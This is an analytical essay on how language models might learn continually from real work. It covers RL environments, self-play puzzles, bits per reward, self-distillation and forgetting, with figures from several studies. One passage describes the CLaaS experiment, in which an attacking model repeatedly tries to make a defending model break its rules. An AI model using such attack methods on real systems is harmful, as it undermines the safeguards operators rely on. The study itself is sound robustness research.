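Money helps less with Patel's other examples, which include winning court cases and building a business. A lawyer can't hold the same trial again with one question changed. A founder may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and by then the market has changed and many other decisions have affected the result. Patel traces the difficulty to poor sample efficiency. A person can learn something from one lost case, but today's models need so many attempts that they can learn only where attempts are easy to repeat.

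This seems right, but replay is only one way to get enough attempts. Cursor Tab and Taobao's query suggestions both learned from live use, which can't be replayed. Training needs many comparable attempts with quick results. A simulator or a very large number of users can provide these, but courts and start-ups do not.

Developers can still break such work into parts. ChinaTalk lists law and finance among the fields where they train models in environments, and suppliers hire professionals to write the grading rules. A model might draft a thousand versions of the same motion and learn from scores based on an expert's rubric. The reward would then measure whether a draft satisfies the rubric rather than whether it would persuade a judge.

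### From a missing skill to a new release

Cursor's five-hour cycle is fast partly because the users and their work already exist. Using an environment to teach a missing skill takes more stages, and the training itself may be slow. Developers can run rollouts in parallel, but on-policy updates must happen one after another because each update requires attempts from the model produced by the previous one.

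Suppose a model needs 200 updates to learn a skill. If the slowest rollout for each update takes five minutes, the rollouts take about 17 hours. ChinaTalk cites a finding that rollouts account for more than 70% of the time in RL post-training, so the run would last about a day. If the slowest rollouts took half an hour, it would last about six days. More chips would not shorten the wait for the slowest rollout, though a developer could save time by training on slightly out-of-date data.

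The other entries in this table are rough estimates.

| Stage | Coding skill, existing repository | New business application |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and describe the gap | 1 day | 1 week |
| Build the sandbox, tasks and grader | 1–3 days | 3–8 weeks |
| Remove loopholes and set the difficulty | 1–3 days | 1–2 weeks |
| Train | 1 day | 6 days |
| Test and release | Hours to 2 days | 2–7 days |
| Total | About 4–10 days | About 6–13 weeks |

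The slower total is comparable to the roughly two months between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. Larger developers also improve models this way, without repeating pretraining. According to ChinaTalk, the improvements from Anthropic's Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 came entirely from post-training. Each release combines work on many skills, so the interval between releases doesn't show how long any one skill took.

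A developer with hundreds of environments in preparation could still release a new checkpoint every day, just as a car factory can finish a car every minute even though each one takes many hours to build. Users would see constant improvement, but a user who reported a particular weakness might wait three months for the fix. Training more often would barely shorten that wait, because preparation and testing take most of the time in both columns.

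### Practice that the model sets for itself

The longest stages would take less time if a model could write its own tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which one language model both proposes coding puzzles and solves them. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output, one of which is missing. For example, if the program squares a number and adds one, the model may have to predict the output for 3, which is 10, or find an input that gives 10, for which 3 and −3 are both correct. When the program is missing, the model sees a few pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that also works on hidden pairs.

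The programming language Python acts as the referee. It runs each proposed program to find the correct answer, rejects programs that crash or use certain risky functions, and runs the rest twice to check that the output stays the same. Then the model tries to solve the puzzle several times. If r is its average success rate, the reward for having proposed the puzzle is

0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and otherwise 1 − r

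When the model attempts a puzzle eight times, the puzzle receives a reward of 0.875 if the model solves it once, 0.5 if it solves it four times, and 0 if it always or never solves it. The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzles that the model can solve at all, although Zhao and colleagues describe their target as moderate difficulty. Correct solutions receive a separate reward, and training updates the same weights for proposing and solving puzzles.

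The system began with a single program that only returns its input. Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, and tested them on standard problems written by people.

| Billions of weights | Coding average | Maths average | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | +5.7 |
| 7 | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | +10.2 |
| 14 | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | +13.2 |

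The 7-billion-weight model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. The paper's title refers to the absence of such problems, but the base models had already learned from a great deal of human code and text. The method worked less well on a weaker base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when trained on a set of human-selected problems.

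Absolute Zero can supply as many new training tasks as needed, but only of one kind: puzzles whose right answers can be found by running Python code, even if nobody has seen the puzzle before. It accepts only programs that behave the same way every time. Most office work can't be checked automatically like this.

Patel's more speculative proposal, which he calls "dreaming", would extend the idea to such work. After a long session, a model would write environments that imitate what it had seen of the user's job, practise in them and update its weights. (Anthropic's feature of the same name only rewrites an agent's notes.) He cites as a precedent EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after two hours each. It simulates dozens of steps for each one it takes in the real game, using a lot of computing to make up for having little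 real experience. Patel acknowledges that a workplace is much harder to simulate than a game.

Practice in a simulation adds no facts about the real job. Suppose a model watches a firm process 40 invoices and concludes that those above $5,000 need a manager's approval, when the firm actually requires approval for invoices from new suppliers. Practising on 10,000 simulated invoices could make the model very reliable at applying the wrong rule. Simulated practice looks more promising for skills that don't depend on such guesses, such as finding the right screens in the accounting software. A developer could also keep some of the firm's real invoices out of the simulation and reject any update that made the model do worse on them, though one user may not provide enough invoices to detect a small decline.

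### How far the skills transfer

If practice in some environments made a model better at everything else, developers wouldn't need a separate environment for each job, and replayability would matter much less. According to Patel, the leading developers are betting on this, hoping that enough varied practice will produce an agent that can work out what to do in any new situation, including in a courtroom or at a startup.

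Absolute Zero offers weaker support than it first seems to. Its models trained only on code puzzles, yet the 7-billion-weight coder model gained 15.2 points in maths. Zhao and colleagues compare this with six other models trained on coding problems, which gained an average of 0.65 points, less than a twentieth as much. However, four of those six started from a version of Qwen2.5 that had already been through ordinary post-training and averaged 37.0 in maths, so they had less room to improve. The other two started from the same coder model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, about a quarter of Absolute Zero's gain.

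It is also unclear what transferred. When Zhao and colleagues applied their method to the plain Qwen2.5 base model, its maths average rose from 27.5 to about 38.4, only slightly above the 37.0 that ordinary post-training had achieved. Much of the gain may have come from bringing out maths that the model had learned in pretraining. Code and maths are also similar, since both involve short, exact problems with definite answers.

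Evidence from the industry is less encouraging, but it is only opinion. Chetan Rane, who manages Scale AI's environments, told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but that there are "fundamental limitations". To teach a model to use banking websites, his company tries to cover almost every step a user might take. One supplier told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has remarked that models can get worse when given longer contexts than they were trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it.

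Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that developers would not pay to teach models Excel if they expected the models to learn it on the job. This is suggestive, but developers may also pay because teaching a common tool once can be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Training on one kind of task can also harm other skills, as it did when Kongsilp's customer-service model trained mostly on airline tasks. A developer who adds environments one at a time therefore has to retest the old skills as well as the new one.

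## How much one small update can teach

A model can attempt the same task thousands of times in a reinforcement-learning environment, but usually only once in a real job. Suppose a coding agent spends an hour helping a small retailer find out why a sales report shows totals a hundred times too large. It investigates several wrong explanations before the owner mentions that the database stores prices in cents. The agent then fixes the report. The whole session is 20,000 tokens long.

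A developer could turn this session into a weight update in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the transcript. RL rewards the model because the report now works. On-policy self-distillation trains the model to behave the same way without the session in its input as it does with it.

### Three objectives for one session

In the formulas below, yₜ is token number t, hₜ is everything that comes before it, including the request, and π(yₜ | hₜ) is the probability the model gives that token. Supervised fine-tuning minimises

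loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | hₜ)

where the sum runs over the transcript. A token the model thought had a 1% chance adds 4.6 to the loss, while one with a 99% chance adds 0.01, so the update comes mostly from text that surprised the model. Some of that is useful, such as the remark about cents. The rest includes the owner's typos, the exact wording of error messages and the agent's own wrong explanations. Dwarkesh Patel objects that people don't get better at their jobs by memorising a transcript of each day. A developer can cut the transcript down to the correct solution, but then somebody has to decide what was correct.

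RL on a single attempt has a very similar loss:

loss = − A · Σₜ log π(yₜ | hₜ)

The sum now covers only the tokens the agent wrote, and the advantage, A, is the reward minus the reward the developer expected. If the expected reward was 0.6 and the repaired report earns 1, then A is 0.4. The update reinforces every token the agent wrote with the same weight of 0.4, including those in the wrong explanations. GRPO estimates the expected reward from several attempts at the same task. With only one attempt, the developer needs another way to estimate it, such as a second network that predicts rewards.

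Self-distillation compares two sets of probabilities:

loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ q(· | c, hₜ) )

The dot stands for all possible next tokens, and c is the extra material, here the finished session. The teacher, q, is a copy of the model with c in its input, and the student, π, is the model without it. The tokens in hₜ come from an attempt by the student, so the training covers situations the student gets into. The loss contains no reward, so the student learns only from the difference the session makes to the model's choices.

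### What a pass or a fail can carry

In information theory, an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. A coin toss carries one bit, and an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance carries about ten. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning the result gives on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is never more than one, and it reaches one only when p is 50%. When one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a success carries 9.97 bits but contributes only 0.001 × 9.97 ≈ 0.010 to the average. The near-certain failures contribute another 0.001, for a total of about 0.011 bits per attempt. A thousand such attempts carry about 11 bits between them.

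Patel's earlier post *bits per sample* compares this with being shown the right answer, which gives −log₂ p bits.

| Chance of success | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 9.97 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The last column assumes an answer one token long. A worked solution of several hundred tokens can carry far more information, although much of it may be about wording.

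The one-bit limit applies to the weight update as well as to the score. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains why. A policy-gradient update multiplies the direction that would make the attempt more probable by the advantage. The direction comes from the model's own attempt, so only the advantage depends on the grader. An advantage with two possible values can therefore reveal at most one bit about what the grader rewards. A ten-point scale could reveal up to 3.3 bits. The limit is specific to policy-gradient algorithms, and a method that also trained a model to predict how its environment responds could learn more from each attempt.

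If RL supplies so little information, a very small adapter should be able to hold it. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on two sets of maths problems. Adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, reached the same peak performance as training all the weights. A rank-1 adapter adds 8,192 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and about 3 million across the whole model, while the larger run supplied at most 320,000 bits (roughly 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each). Thinking Machines Lab found similar results with a Qwen3 model on a larger and harder set of problems.

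Supervised training uses up an adapter's capacity faster. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that memorising typical training text takes about one bit per token, and cites earlier research in which networks stored about two bits per weight. On those figures, a rank-1 adapter would be full after about 6 million tokens. In the supervised experiments, small adapters started to fall behind full training once the dataset grew large enough, while larger ones kept up.

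The result matters for frequent retraining because training an adapter takes about two thirds of the computation of full training, a figure also given in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work. Adapters are also small enough that storing one for each user is practical. But the experiment shows only that a small adapter can hold what the model learns, not that the model can learn it from fewer attempts. The rank-1 adapter still needed hundreds of thousands of attempts.

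### Why a few bits can still change a model

RL works very well, even though it looks almost useless when measured in bits of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, suggests that this is because all of the information in a reward concerns success at the task, while most of the information in a text does not. In the retailer's transcript, most of it concerns which of several equally good phrases came next. According to the post, RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, and it works better than imitating the model's own successful attempts, even though imitation gives a signal on every token. The post presents these as general observations, without supporting figures.

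The explanation is plausible, and it fits the success of tiny adapters. It also accounts for the limits of RL, since a few bits can adjust a model that is already close to succeeding but can't teach it a language from scratch. However, a single update can use many attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, trained on 32 questions per update with 16 attempts at each, so ten such updates would use 5,120 attempts. That is very few by pretraining standards, but far more than one person's work provides.

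### Distilling a session into the weights

For the retailer's session, self-distillation would work like this:

1. The student receives the original request without the session and starts writing a new attempt.
2. The teacher receives the same request, the full session and the student's attempt so far.
3. Both assign probabilities to the next token. Where the attempt states the unit of the prices, suppose the student gives "dollars" 80% and "cents" 20%, while the teacher, which has read the owner's remark, gives them 10% and 90%.
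4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's and leaves the teacher as it is.

At that token the loss is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36. At the next token both may expect a full stop, so the loss is about zero and nothing changes. The update is therefore concentrated on the tokens where the session matters, and the loss shows which word was wrong, not just that the attempt failed. If the student's attempt involves querying the database, though, someone has to supply a copy of the database or use the original recorded attempt instead.

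Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested a version in which c is an expert's worked example. They mostly used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. On a task of choosing the right software tool and calling it correctly, the model succeeded 42% of the time without an example and 100% of the time with the relevant example in its input. They read 50 of the answers the model gave with an example and found valid reasoning in all of them, which suggests that it was doing more than copying.

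They then tested whether the method could teach new facts. They collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters from 2025, which the model had never seen, and GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about them. The indirect questions (last column below), such as which countries needed international aid that year, depend on the new facts without mentioning them.

| Method | Fully correct | Correct but incomplete allowed | Indirect questions |
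|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the input | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Self-distillation came within two points of giving the model the article. The 9% from training on raw articles is at least as relevant to the retailer, because that method is the closest in the table to training on a raw transcript. The more successful methods used question-and-answer material about five times as long as the articles, and the self-distillation runs typically went through it four times. When the teacher was given the article without the worked answer, the student's score fell from 89% to 75%. A work session doesn't come with questions and answers, so another model would have to write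 them.

In self-distillation, the student can learn only what the teacher can use. On science questions, the method did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but better by four points with a 7-billion-weight model and by seven with a 14-billion-weight one. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the trend to the larger models' better in-context learning. If that is right, the method should suit today's leading models, which are much larger, but the experiment did not test models of that size.

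In a second test, imitation made a reasoning model less accurate. Olmo-3-7B-Think normally reasons at length before answering, but the medical training data contained answers without reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to write shorter responses, and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation instead raised accuracy to 43.7%, with responses nearly as long as before. The student kept reasoning at length because its teacher did too. This similarity between student and teacher also makes it difficult to change a model's habits substantially. Shenfeld and colleagues had trouble using self-distillation to turn a model that doesn't reason into one that does.

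Self-distillation took about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student has to write its own attempts. Students also picked up odd phrases, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. The teacher worked best when its weights were a running average of the student's recent weights. The student learned less when the teacher never changed, and training became unstable when the teacher copied every change in the student.

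### When the student has already gone wrong

Suppose the student assumes early on that prices are in dollars and writes 3,000 tokens of code on that basis. The teacher can correct the assumption at the token where it appears. After that, the teacher has to predict how code that already uses dollars continues, and the most likely continuation often uses dollars too. Patel mentions this problem in a footnote and considers it fixable.

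*Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a capable student only on problems it was getting wrong, which are the ones a developer would most like a model to learn from. The student came to agree more closely with the teacher, but its accuracy on new problems fell. Training directly on the reference solution didn't fix this, and a further round of distillation only brought the student back to where it had started. Lenient marking could hide the failure. One apparent gain of 11.7% shrank to 0.8% when the marking required a verified final answer.

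The difficulty grows with the length of the work. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) argues that the teacher's guidance becomes less useful the further it follows the student's text. The late part of an attempt then doesn't improve, which makes the text even less familiar to the teacher at the next update, so the useful part of the attempt can get shorter as training goes on. For an agent that works for hours, the teacher could end up unable to help with most of the session.

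*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that even a better teacher doesn't guarantee a better student under a broad class of self-distillation losses, including the one above. For example, suppose three possible answers earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The student chooses them 5%, 75% and 20% of the time, for an average reward of 0.425. The teacher chooses them 50%, 5% and 45% of the time, for an average of 0.525. Training makes the student choose the middle answer less often. But because the student rarely chooses the best answer, small updates at first shift most of that probability to the worst one, and the average reward falls.

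Researchers are trying several fixes. *DTDD* (2026) looks for the stretch of text where the student and teacher start to disagree strongly, then has the teacher write everything from the start of that stretch for the student to imitate. *Pass the Baton* (2026) lists other methods that cut off the student's attempts at a fixed length, have the teacher rewrite them, or mix the two models' text token by token. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) proposes training the teacher to recover from the student's mistakes, because that is a different skill from solving a problem from the beginning.

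Shenfeld and colleagues found that students learned more from their own fresh attempts than from fixed sets of text written by the teacher. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues that attempts collected once from the original student often work even better. If both are right, whether the student wrote the attempts matters more than how recent they are. That could make learning from real work easier, because records of real use contain the student's own attempts but are always somewhat out of date.

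### Combining written lessons with weight updates

A failed attempt often produces text as well as a reward of zero, such as a program's error message or a user's explanation of what is wrong. Ordinary RL doesn't use this text as a training signal. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, use it by combining RL with GEPA, the method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions. They call the combination Fast-Slow Training because the instructions change quickly and the weights change slowly.

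Before each round of six weight updates, GEPA uses recent attempts and their errors to write four or eight alternative sets of instructions. The model then attempts each problem several times under the different instructions, and RL compares the rewards across all those attempts. The experiments mostly used Qwen3-8B.

| Task | Fewer training steps to reach RL's best score | Estimated ceiling, RL alone | Estimated ceiling, Fast-Slow Training |
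|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 3.0 times | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Maths | 1.4 times | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Checking claims against several documents | 3.0 times | 17.3% | 25.0% |

The ceilings are extrapolated from curves fitted to each run, so they are less certain than the measured speed-ups. At ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Tiwari and colleagues summarised the result as up to three times the sample efficiency of RL alone. The step count excludes the extra computing needed to search for better instructions.

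A task that required finding a path between two points in a network shows why Fast-Slow Training learns faster than RL alone. The untrained model almost never solved it. RL alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps, as expected when nearly every attempt fails and carries almost no information. Fast-Slow Training began to earn rewards around step 50, because the written feedback showed where each path went wrong. RL could then learn from those few early successes.

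Fast-Slow Training also adapted better than RL alone when the task changed. In one run, the task changed every 200 steps, from checking claims to predicting program output and then to physics. On the second task, RL alone improved from 18.5% to only 21.1%, while Fast-Slow Training reached 39.8%.

Much of what the system learned stayed in its written instructions. On the claim-checking task, the trained weights and new instructions together scored 21.2%. The trained weights scored 11.6% with the old instructions, and the new instructions scored 10.6% with the old weights. A simple attempt to distil the instructions into the weights did not match the combined system. This is evidence for keeping a notes file alongside retraining, and against assuming that a developer can easily move all its contents into the weights later. Cutting the number of attempts threefold, from 30,000 to 10,000, would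 be valuable to a developer, but 10,000 is still far more than a single user can supply.

### Learning from a hundred scenarios

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, tested learning from an amount of experience much closer to what one person might provide. Their system trains an adapter for Qwen3-8B while the model is in use and loads each new version into the running service. They gave it 100 scenarios in sequence, once each. In each scenario, the model had to follow several rules while another model tried up to three times to make it break one. The attacking model adapted as the defending model improved, and a program checked every response.

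That comes to at most 300 graded responses. To get more out of them, the system keeps recent responses in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly, with a correction factor because an older version of the model wrote them. Fallah and colleagues compared self-distillation with two RL methods suited to single attempts, and with a model that kept its old weights but had the feedback from earlier scenarios in its input. Each figure is an average of nine runs.

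| Method | Success on scenarios not yet seen | Final success on all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier feedback in the input | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ (RL) | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| PPO (RL) | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The middle column is better evidence that the model learned something general, because the final column includes scenarios it had trained on. PPO improved from 27.2% to 49.0% using 300 passes and failures, which carry at most 300 bits, about as much as 38 characters of plain text. This supports the view that a small amount of well-targeted information can improve a model substantially. Self-distillation gained much more, partly because its teacher received written feedback as well as the score.

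Feedback in the input did not help the model without training, even though self-distillation depends on in-context learning. But in self-distillation the teacher had comments on the response it was correcting, while the model without training had to apply comments on old scenarios to a new one with different rules. That model was also small, and its feedback came as a raw log of up to 20,000 tokens, from which the oldest entries dropped out. A stronger model with well-organised notes might have done much better.

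Reusing old responses made a large difference. With REINFORCE++, the final success rate was 31.2% when the system discarded each response after one weight update and 43.9% when it kept responses for 25 updates, but training collapsed at 50. With self-distillation, the success rate rose from 45.3% to 75.2% over the same range and was still improving at 50. This tolerance for older data would suit long tasks, where a user may not judge the result until several newer checkpoints have come out.

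The lesson may have been unusually easy. After every broken rule, the feedback was that the user's message was an attack and that the original instructions took priority. A general habit of suspicion could therefore explain much of the gain, just as a habit of pressing the buy button explained the progress of Kongsilp's shopping models. The scenarios contained only attackers, so a model that had also become suspicious of ordinary users might have scored just as well. The retailer's agent would instead have to learn facts that apply to one shop, which no single habit can cover.

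### Working memory is not knowledge

In a footnote, Patel compares how much a model stores per token when it reads and when it trains, using Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights. For every token the model reads, each of its 80 layers keeps 2,048 two-byte numbers for later use, for a total of 327,680 bytes (320 KB). At 16 bits each, the weights take up 1.12 trillion bits, or about 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens the model trained on. The model therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage per token when it reads as when it trains.

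Almost none of the 320 KB is new information, so the calculation, though correct, doesn't show that a model learns 35 million times as much by reading. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a token can teach a model at most about 16 bits, and only about 3 once the model has become good at predicting text. The rest is computed from that token, the earlier text and the weights, so a computer could delete it all and recompute it from a few bytes of text.

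The figure of 0.075 bits is no better as a measure of learning. Training on the same text twice would halve it, even if the model learned more the second time. A similar calculation for GPT-4 in the Oxford analysis gives about 3 bits per token, forty times the figure for Llama. Nearly all of the difference comes from how many tokens each model trained on per weight and how many bits the calculation allows per weight, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 learned forty times as much from each token.

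The comparison still shows why developers can't let every user's working memory grow forever, since a million tokens at 320 KB each would take up 320 GB. Testing what a model can do afterwards is a better way to compare learning. In the experiment with the 2025 disasters, the model answered 91% of questions correctly with the article in its input and 89% after self-distillation. Self-distillation took a great deal of extra material and repetition, but the two scores differed by two percentage points rather than by a factor of millions.

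### What a week of work could teach

Imagine that an agent completes 40 tasks for one person in a week, each 50,000 tokens long, for a total of 2 million tokens.

With RL on the outcomes, 40 pass-or-fail verdicts carry at most 40 bits of information, or about 29 if the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Patel imagines a user giving a single thumbs up or thumbs down at the end of the week, which as a reward would carry at most one bit. Rewards like these might slightly strengthen a habit that already works most of the time. They couldn't teach the model that the database stores prices in cents unless the agent treated prices as cents in some tasks and not in others, often enough for the difference to show up in the verdicts.

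Supervised fine-tuning on the transcript would supply up to about 2 million bits, at one bit per token. Even a rank-1 adapter might have room for that, so storage isn't the obstacle. But most of those bits would concern wording, and the 9% score after training on raw articles suggests the model could recall few of the facts. Supervised training on well-chosen questions and answers did far better, but those had to be written first.

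Self-distillation is the most promising of the three. It could plausibly teach a capable model the facts and procedures that came up during the week and correct some of its mistakes. It can't teach anything the model fails to understand with the session in its context. Most models can't take in 2 million tokens at once, so a developer would probably have to split the week into sessions, have a model write practice questions about each, and check that the lessons were true. The weakest results would probably come from long tasks that went wrong early.

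All of these are estimates. The measurements above come mainly from small models trained with expert examples, clean articles or a program that graded every response. No published experiment appears to have updated a leading model's weights on data from one person's ordinary week and then measured how well it worked for that person the next week. Such an experiment would naturally include a comparison with the same model using a good notes file, with its weights unchanged.

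Such a test would need many people. With only 40 tasks, chance could easily move a success rate of 80% by six points in either direction. To reliably detect an improvement from 80% to 85%, researchers would need about 900 tasks for each method, which is roughly what 23 people would do in the following week.

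## What repeated updates erase

Training a model on a week of work might teach it something useful, but the same update can damage unrelated abilities. A developer who releases a new version once a year has time to find and repair the damage. With a release every few hours, losses too small to notice in any one update can add up over hundreds of updates.

### Why learning one thing damages another

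A language model uses many of the same weights to write code, translate French and read invoices, so training that changes them for one task changes them for the others too.

Suppose a tiny model's three weights are 1, 1 and 0. An old question uses the first two, and the model answers with their sum, 2, which is correct. A new question uses the last two. The right answer is 3, but the model gives 1. Ordinary training raises both of those weights by 1, to 2 and 1, which corrects the new answer but changes the old one to 3, which is wrong. Weights of 1, 1 and 2 would have answered both questions correctly, but nothing steered training towards them, because the loss measured only the error on the new question.

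In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer (2 million weights) on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing their digits, sorting the digits and adding with a limit of 1,000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

Surprising material can do more damage than familiar material. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove a limit on the harm from one training step, which for small steps is roughly

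increase in loss on old tasks ≤ C · η · √L

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, L is the loss on the new material, and C is a constant that depends on the network. At the same learning rate, the ceiling on damage is twice as high for a batch with a loss of 4 as for a batch with a loss of 1, though the actual damage may be far smaller.

Even correct training examples can cause forgetting. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may always write the same one, and supervised fine-tuning makes the model copy that preference. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple classifier that chooses the phrase with the highest score. If the teacher favours one way of saying "yes" more strongly than any way of saying "no", training raises the score of that "yes" phrase, which can then score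 highest even on questions where the answer is "no". RL rewards every correct phrase equally, so in this classifier it creates no such preference. The proof covers a linear model with two possible answers, which is much simpler than a language model, but it identifies one way imitation could do harm that RL avoids.

### Evidence that RL forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on four new tasks, training each model on only one. A 3-billion-weight Qwen model learned maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model learned to pick up a can. RL used a pass-or-fail reward with no KL penalty. Because any method can forget less by learning less, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method reached.

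Scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed almost the same as the new skill improved with reinforcement learning, but fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most sharply in maths, where even small gains came with large losses.

Their explanation is that RL finds a solution close to the starting model. Suppose the model answers a question with correct phrase A 40% of the time, correct phrase B 10% of the time, and something wrong the other 50%. Training only on the model's own correct attempts produces 80% A and 20% B, and the new model's KL divergence from the old one is 0.69. Imitating a teacher that always writes B moves the model towards 100% B and a divergence of 2.30. Both models would always answer correctly, but the second would have moved much further from the starting model.

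Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this distance predicts forgetting in a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even and recognised items of clothing. They retrained it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The divergence between the old and new models on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while measures of how far the weights moved explained only 34–58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

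In a more direct test on the digit network, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would change the model's behaviour least, then used them for supervised fine-tuning. The model forgot even less than it did with RL. RL's advantage therefore comes from where the training examples lead the model, and supervised training can have the same advantage if its examples are close enough to what the model already does.

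In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on instruction-following, general knowledge or arithmetic, and tested their other abilities as well as safety behaviour, which fine-tuning often erodes. RL matched or beat supervised fine-tuning on most of the new tasks without noticeable losses elsewhere. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain the result.

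Forgetting depended on whether the training data was on-policy. Training on correct answers collected once from the original model still caused considerable forgetting, but collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the training questions greatly reduced it. This is encouraging for a five-hour cycle, because data that is a few hours old may be fresh enough.

### When RL does forget

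Both studies trained on one new task, whereas Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained on five in a row. Their benchmark, MRCL, combines medical questions, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts, all involving images. To reduce the chance that the models had already seen the material, they chose datasets released between May and October 2025 on which the models started with low scores. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 4 billion weights. The last column, backward transfer, is calculated from the first two.

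| Method | Average right after learning each task | Average after all five | Backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | −28.1 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | −13.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | −8.2 |
| GSPO, a newer RL method | 70.1% | 55.9% | −17.7 |
| CPO, the paper's own method | 69.7% | 67.3% | −3.0 |

After GRPO training on all five tasks, the model scored 15.3% on navigation, down from 20.8% before any training. Its average on a separate set of general benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1%. RL can therefore cause a lot of forgetting, but in both papers it caused less than supervised fine-tuning, and here only about half as much.

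Luo and colleagues blame a mismatch in the usual KL penalty. The penalty compares the new and old models on questions from the current task. A model that is learning to read financial charts pays for changing how it reads charts, which it has to do, and pays nothing for changing how it navigates. They prove that the loss of score on an earlier task is at most

B · √(H · D / 2)

where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the *earlier* task. The guarantee is very loose. For responses of 1,000 tokens scored from 0 to 1, D would have to stay below 0.00002 to rule out a loss of more than ten points. But it does put the measurement in the right place.

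The evidence against the ordinary penalty is mixed. The penalty improved final accuracy in the 4-billion-weight model, as the table shows, but lowered it from 44.3% to 42.3% in the 2-billion-weight model. These results don't directly contradict *RL's Razor*, which used divergence to predict forgetting and trained without the penalty. The more serious problem for *RL's Razor* is that measuring divergence on new material may miss changes in behaviour on very different old material.

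In a robotics study, *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) found little forgetting even without special protection against it. They used RL and a low-rank adapter to train large models for controlling a robot arm, teaching them one task after another. The models lost less than 2 points on earlier tasks and often improved at tasks they had never practised. They also retained knowledge well over a run of 30 tasks. Hu and colleagues then removed one component of the method at a time.

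| Version | Final success rate | Points forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| RL, large model and adapter | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of RL | 29.9% | 78.7 |
| A 12-million-weight model instead of the large one | 13.1% | 11.4 |
| All weights trained, no adapter | 7.3% | 40.9 |

RL alone was not enough to prevent forgetting. The small model's 11.4 looks mild only because it had little left to forget. Hu and colleagues found that new training interfered less with old knowledge in the large model, probably because a network with billions of weights can change in many ways that barely affect what it already knows.

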